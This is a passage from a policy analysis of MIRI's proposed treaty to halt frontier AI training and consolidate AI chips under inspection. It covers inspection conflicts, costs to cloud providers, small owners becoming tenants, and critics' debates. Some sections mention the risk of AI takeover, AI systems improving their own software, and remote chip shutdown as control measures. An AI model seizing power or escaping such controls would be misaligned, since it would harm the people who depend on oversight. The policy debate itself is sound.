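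Some existing rules would conflict with inspections. Heim and colleagues note that American law requires companies to keep arms-related data from foreign persons, and that data centres with health records must take specific precautions. A provider that stores weapons designs for a defence contractor could not let Chinese inspectors near those machines without breaking the law. Either Congress would have to create an exception or the provider would have to move the data to another building.

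To limit what inspectors learn, both of MIRI's drafts say that verification methods should be secure, as narrow as possible, and designed to avoid exposing military secrets and user data. Under the September draft, the agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. The November version offers weaker protection, because the Coalition Technical Body must pass what it receives to the United States and China. If this includes the code submitted for approval, a French company's training methods could reach the governments of two countries that have their own AI companies.

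The drafts allow different protocols for military and intelligence sites. The September text says only that the approach would depend on how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. The November text adds that sensitive sites might, for example, have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when inspectors do enter. Scher and colleagues expect some agencies to want no monitoring at all, but say that inspectors would still need to verify that these sites weren't doing dangerous AI work, and that the American and Chinese governments would negotiate the details through the Technical Body.

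MIRI's proposal acknowledges that different monitoring protocols for different sites could damage the agreement if countries saw them as unfair. The problem is more serious than it appears, because a secret government project would probably use a military site, where inspectors would have the least access. Monitoring there would have to be mostly automated, although the equipment is still immature. An agreement could require the same level of certainty everywhere and vary only the method, but for now that might mean keeping the AI chips at some military sites switched off.

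Lighter inspections for sensitive sites would also affect commercial providers, since some of them store classified government data. Inspectors could examine a hyperscaler's data halls for the Pentagon less closely than its other halls. The drafts set no test for calling a site sensitive, so providers would have a reason to seek government contracts that brought lighter inspections. A competitor without such contracts would face more intrusive inspections for the same work.

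Besides the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, Scher and colleagues cite American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a meat inspector present. Both groups of inspectors work for the plant's own government, so the examples support continuous monitoring better than monitoring by a rival.

### What providers could lose

A provider's immediate commercial loss depends on how many of its chips now train models. Providers don't usually publish the split between training and inference. At the illustrative campus, the 50,000 chips used for training cost about $1.5 billion at 2025 prices. If the provider found no other customers for them and the chips lasted four years, it would lose about $375 million of hardware value a year.

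The same calculation gives a rough figure for the industry. The five American hyperscalers held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would cost $420 billion at $30,000 each. That unit price is probably too high for newer chips, which do more computing per dollar, and for the TPUs that Google helps design.

| Share of capacity used for work that would end | Hardware affected at the example campus | Hardware affected at the five hyperscalers |
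|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $0.6 billion | $84 billion |
| 40 percent | $1.2 billion | $168 billion |
| 60 percent | $1.8 billion | $252 billion |

These amounts are what the chips cost, and providers would lose less if they could use the chips for inference. Demand for existing models might keep growing as businesses found more uses for them. A production cap would also make installed chips scarcer and so more valuable. But developers that stopped training new models might cancel leases, and releasing millions of chips at once would push rental prices down. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

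Future spending is probably at greater risk than existing chips. NVIDIA alone sold $111 billion of AI computing hardware in nine months of 2025, much of it to companies expecting to train larger models. If a cap allowed little more than replacing existing chips, providers would have land, power contracts and half-finished buildings for chips that nobody was allowed to make. Providers might also demand payment from AI developers with long rental contracts for capacity the developers could no longer use for training. Courts would have to decide whether the treaty excused the developers from paying.

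Providers with large existing sites might gain in one respect, because a production cap would make it hard for new competitors to buy chips. They could keep their data centres in place and earn money from inference for years.

### Small owners as tenants

Cloud companies own many of the monitored sites that could take in chips from small clusters. The chips' owners would become tenants who depend on the provider for space, electricity, repairs and access.

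Providers would need a lot of power and rack space to host chips from small clusters. If small clusters held 5 percent of the 40 million H100-equivalents that existed in September 2026, those 2 million would need about 2.8 gigawatts at the power use of H100s, as much as 20 sites with 100,000 chips each. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing capacity. Providers might have spare electricity if they had switched off chips used for training, but the idle chips would still occupy the racks.

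A small owner would have little bargaining power, because keeping the chips at home would be illegal and only monitored sites could take them. Neither draft limits the rent a host may charge or requires it to accept every owner. A start-up might have to place its servers with Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which sell competing AI services. As the site's operator, the host would have to declare what the start-up's chips were doing.

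Heim and colleagues acknowledge that giving cloud companies a regulatory role could affect competition, but they expect the effect to be limited because their plan covers only very large jobs and the providers that can host them. That reasoning doesn't apply to MIRI's proposal, which starts at 16 chips and would move other people's hardware into the providers' buildings.

Governments could reduce the problem by using publicly owned computing centres, or companies that rent out space but don't sell AI services. They could also require hosts to accept small owners at regulated prices and let tenants report their work directly to inspectors. Both treaty texts allow these measures, since they require only that the facility be declared and monitored. Without them, a few companies would control more of the world's existing AI computing under the treaty.

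## What critics of the book said about chip consolidation

At least three of the more than 20 published reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention its limit on AI chips or the plan to gather them. Most reviewers focused on the book's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called that argument urgent but "not well developed", and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book an extreme proposal to outlaw promising AI progress.

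*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for Asterisk magazine, directly discusses the chip limit. Policy researcher Peter Wildeford's review lists the monitored consolidation of computing hardware among the book's main points, and Max Harms of MIRI quotes that list in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Another reviewer dismisses the eight-GPU rule and the book's other policies as nonsense.

Grace Byron of the Washington Post, quoted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), found the book's instructions vague. That complaint applies less to the treaty draft published with the book, which covers deadlines and serial numbers.

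The more useful debate took place afterwards, in forum threads where MIRI's staff answered objections. Readers can use these threads to find weak steps in the reasoning, but not to judge how a regime would perform. Most participants already took the risk from AI seriously, so the threads are also poor evidence of how chipmakers, voters or governments would react.

### Whether the limit is far too low

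Collier points out that a frontier training run in 2025 used tens of thousands of GPUs, while the book's limit is eight. MIRI intends the gap to be wide so that unmonitored clusters stay harmless as algorithms improve. But MIRI needs a good argument for a limit thousands of times below anything that has proved dangerous.

One reader of the November agreement proposed raising the limit on unmonitored clusters to about 64 H100s. The reader argued that the largest training run of 2025 had caused no catastrophe, so a limit would be low enough if a cluster under it needed 50 years to match that run, even after algorithms improved tenfold.

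MIRI answered that the reader's calculation was meant to prevent runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while MIRI wants to prevent any above 10^24. With 8-bit arithmetic, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The reader also left little margin for better algorithms, since Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold every year.

A limit of 64 H100-equivalents would still have a large practical advantage, because governments would have to find roughly 28,000 clusters instead of 113,000. In the illustrative distribution of cluster sizes used earlier, about three-quarters of the clusters above 16 H100-equivalents are below 64, and together they hold only an eighth of the world's capacity. However, each exempt owner could finish a forbidden run in half a year, which is short enough to be worth trying.

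Collier also argues that the chip rules can't be separated from the book's other claims, such as that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Harms replies that the argument doesn't require a single AI, and that nobody at MIRI thinks computing power will be irrelevant. Tracking chips does seem separable from the book's other claims, since several people who reject its near-certainty about extinction support tracking. The very low limit is much harder to separate because it depends on MIRI's view of how little computation could be dangerous.

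### The cost to the economy

According to Collier, mainstream AI safety organisations think MIRI's policies can't be implemented and "would tank the global economy if they were." Harms asked how monitoring chips could do that, since hardly anyone keeps eight top GPUs at home and people could go on using today's chatbots. Harms accepted that a halt would lower NVIDIA's share price and forgo the gains from future models, but argued that forgoing growth is different from making people poorer than they are now. Collier replied to Harms's post but did not return to the economic claim.

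Harms is right that monitoring would cost little compared with the value of the chips. But the agreement would also end the training of larger models and cap chip production, which would cost far more. If most of NVIDIA's sales of AI hardware stopped, suppliers, builders and lenders would lose income they already have, making some people poorer. Neither Collier nor Harms estimated the size of that loss.

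### Surveillance and private property

The fullest reply to the charge that chip control means a surveillance state came from outside MIRI, in the blogger Scott Alexander's July 2026 article *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The article defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

Unlike MIRI's ban, Plan A would let AI development continue under a gradually rising ceiling. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, so the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to the deal. Once the technology was ready, either country could halt the chips remotely.

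Alexander compares these rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database. The system annoys doctors and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the controls. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to the 95th. His own estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted guessed from the 20th to the 95th.

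Alexander also argues that people already accept similar rules. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and physical security and to have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Alexander follows the subject but had not heard of these rules at the time, and he knows of no critic of Plan A who objected to them. But the rules were part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, so public indifference to them is weak evidence that American owners would accept inspections at home.

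Alexander's defence works well for MIRI's rules on factories and hyperscalers, but not for its 16-chip limit. Plan A would mainly burden large companies, while MIRI would also make universities and small firms give up physical possession of their servers. The two proposals also differ over what counts as a small training run. Alexander argues that scattered hardware is little threat because the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Relative to the largest runs of 2025, that is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of MIRI's Strict Threshold and 50 times the level at which MIRI wants inspectors involved.

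Alexander's essay also suggests that the surveillance objection is strongest against MIRI's bans on training and research. He contrasts controls on legal medicines with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock police raids and enriched drug cartels. MIRI's agreement has elements of both. It treats owners of monitored chips roughly like pharmacies, but it bans training large models and studying more efficient algorithms. Enforcing these bans through interviews and workplace checks would intrude on people more than counting chips does.

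Harms, who is broadly libertarian, says governments could track chips while leaving "almost everyone's privacy almost entirely intact". Harms compares such tracking to policing nuclear weapons, which most libertarians accept. MIRI concedes that limiting how many chips individuals may own would take something away from them.

Hobbyists who build home servers from old data-centre hardware worry that a fixed limit could eventually cover machines that people run at home, because expensive chips become cheap within a few years. One proposed test is that the rules should never restrict anything an ordinary American wall socket can power. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents easily passes this test at present. A household circuit supplies about 1.4 kilowatts continuously, enough for one H100 at the power it uses in a data centre, while 16 need about 22 kilowatts. If chips kept becoming 40 percent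 more efficient each year, one socket could power 16 H100-equivalents in about eight years. Article VIII would prevent this by stopping work on better chips.

Other critics expect the definition of an AI chip to keep expanding until it covers ordinary computers, as manufacturers design chips just below the threshold and regulators lower it in response. MIRI's limit partly avoids this problem because it applies to chips' combined capacity, so an owner gains nothing by buying a larger number of weaker chips. But even Plan A, a milder proposal, might intervene if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, either by taxing it through a cap-and-trade scheme or by having manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI.

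### Whether governments would ever agree

In a critical review posted on Twitter, the philosopher William MacAskill called the book's proposal "extremely unlikely to happen". He added that a badly implemented version could do harm, because stopping the leading developers would give others time to catch up.

One sentence in MacAskill's response to the book's call to stop AI companies everywhere caused some confusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), took him to oppose even government monitoring of computing power. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought MacAskill meant only that an immediate worldwide ban using crude tools, such as an eight-GPU limit, was unlikely and could backfire. MacAskill agreed that he had worded the sentence poorly and said he "definitely" disagreed that monitoring was bad, since society benefits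 from having more options.

His argument about others catching up is strongest against a halt that binds only the leading companies. Chip consolidation would bind their rivals too, but only if those rivals' governments joined and inspectors could find the chips.

In Wildeford's summary, the book argues that a ban is politically feasible because no leader in Washington, Beijing or Moscow wants to die along with their family. Fear of nuclear war gave rival governments a similar shared interest. The argument works only if leaders believe the danger is real, and the book's critics dispute that it is. IFP reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development, but that is far from accepting a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

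Defenders of a full halt argue that governments could adopt it in stages, starting with the chip records and inspections that Plan A also needs. Once these were working, they say, a halt might require only two or three further decisions. One advocate of a gradual build-up accepted much of this, and thought a halt might even be easier to sell to people who dislike new technology, because Plan A would let AI automate large parts of the economy.

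MacAskill also worries that such an ambitious demand could put people off more modest measures. He described talking to someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but equated the field with stopping AI, an idea that annoyed them. One conversation can't show the overall effect of MIRI's campaign, and MacAskill says he is agnostic about whether it does more good than harm.

### Who would control the chips

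MacAskill also fears that people persuaded by the book might accept intense centralisation of AI development, which could make it easier for a small group of humans to seize power. Chip consolidation raises this problem because it physically gathers a country's chips into a few guarded sites.

The best reply is that under MIRI's proposal, nobody could legally train a more powerful model at those sites, and rival governments would have people monitoring them. Without any agreement, one company or government might build superintelligence first and face no such checks. Alexander makes this argument in defense of Plan A and challenges critics to describe an alternative that has no drawbacks.

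Plan A goes further than MIRI's agreement in trying to spread power. Smaller countries would receive a share of computing capacity for joining. Companies would have to publish the research behind their models, whereas Article VIII of MIRI's agreement would stop people from publishing much of it. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

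Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as its ban on training new openly released models, and drop the parts that disperse it. MIRI's proposal has the same weakness. A register of chips and a way to switch them off would be useful even to a government with no interest in preventing superintelligence, which could keep both after abandoning the rest of the agreement.

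### How the ban would end

MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually, once they know how to do it safely. The November agreement allows for a halt lasting decades, although Scher and colleagues say world leaders might later judge a shorter one acceptable. The coalition's institutions would decide when to relax the rules.

Critics who prefer a gradual build-up don't consider this an exit plan. They would let developers train the most powerful models they could confidently control, then use those models for safety research. They also doubt that a long halt would last, because governments change and countries withdraw. One of them reported that such agreements often broke down in war games.

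If the agency began approving larger models after seeing good evidence of their safety, MIRI's halt would become much like Plan A. The two sides would still disagree about how long to wait and what evidence to require. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with techniques like today's, but he objects that the book often leaves out the condition about techniques. If that condition is essential, the agency needs a way to recognise when techniques have become good enough, which MIRI leaves for later.

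Keeping the chips creates a separate danger, because progress could be very abrupt once the ban ended. Under the same assumptions as before, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The site's owner could begin a training run of that size, more than 850 times as large as the biggest one previously allowed, on the day the limit ended.

MacAskill's views on timing add to this concern, although he did not apply them to stored chips. He leans slightly towards faster AI development now, partly because a shortage of computing power would restrain AI systems that had begun to improve their own software. He also thinks progress limited by chips is easier to control, since data centres take longer to build than software. By that reasoning, the end of a halt would be a bad time to restart AI development, because tens of millions of chips would already be installed.

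MIRI's production cap would reduce the problem by keeping the stock of chips from growing much during the halt. The agency could also raise the training limit tenfold at a time, going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in three steps and allowing tests after each. But the members would have to end the ban deliberately, because a sudden collapse of the agreement would leave no time for these steps.

### Whether cheaper measures would do

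MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 percent, and would respond with many measures that each help a little, including some that slow AI development. Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations see MIRI's position as a rejection of valuable work.

Harms and Bensinger reply that current safety research is useful but insufficient. Bensinger compares the situation to a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which no one would let their family board. MacAskill answers that the book argues for near-certain death, not a 10 percent risk. He says he knows of nobody who puts the risk at 10 percent and also thinks only a worldwide moratorium could reduce it. Scher and colleagues come close to that view when they argue that a risk of about 10 percent would justify a halt, but they don't show that milder measures would fail to reduce it.

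The ban could also delay the safety research that is meant to allow it to be lifted. A critic of the November agreement pointed out that such research benefits from capable models and plenty of chips for experiments, and that Article VIII would make both scarcer. Another participant suggested that safety researchers could ask the international agency for more computing power, and that the agency could provide a data centre if independent experts agreed they needed one. Each request could take months, though, and the agency would have to judge whether the experiments might also make AI more powerful.

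Chip policy depends heavily on which side is right. If milder measures might be enough, governments mainly need to keep open the option of a halt, which requires knowing who owns the large clusters and having tested monitoring methods. In that case, they have no reason yet to move a university's servers. According to Wildeford's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this preparation to readers who reject an immediate ban, although they consider it inadequate alone.

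### Monitoring without a ban

IFP developed a version of that approach in 2026, in response to the AI company employees who had asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. It judged that the evidence of rapid automation was real but that the size of the resulting risks was uncertain, and it proposed 23 preparatory measures. IFP held that any measure had to be useful even if the risks turned out to be small, and that governments should not create a regulatory system that was likely to be misused.

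| | MIRI's November agreement | Plan A | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chips | Covered clusters, and new chips from the factory onwards | Registration of factories, buyers and data centres | Government visibility into sales of US chips |
| Checks on data centres | Continuous monitoring of declared sites | Inspections, with proof of what code is running | A demonstration data centre, and monitoring by intelligence agencies |
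| Limit on AI development | No training above 10^24 FLOP, with few exceptions | A ceiling that rises over time | Thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, not yet defined |
| Remote shutdown of chips | By the Executive Council | By the United States or China | Not among the 23 measures |

IFP overlaps most with MIRI on verification research. It wants government and industry to form a consortium that would build prototypes, run hardware test sites and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. That would allow much larger tests of chip-use verification than those done so far. IFP also proposes that the United States and China prepare verification measures through their existing talks on AI.

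IFP does not recommend consolidating chips or capping how many anyone can hold. It warns that public alarm could lead to "draconian" policies such as a ban on AI data centres, and it thinks Congress should make sure that companies can build more of them and that there is enough electricity. IFP would also tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking machines to extend the American lead, whereas MIRI's agreement would make China an equal founder. Tighter controls might make the Chinese government less willing to admit American inspectors.

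IFP's milder policy could also require more detailed monitoring than MIRI's ban. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. To check that they had done so, an inspector would probably have to read the prompts the models received. An inspector could check much of MIRI's cruder limit on training without reading prompts.
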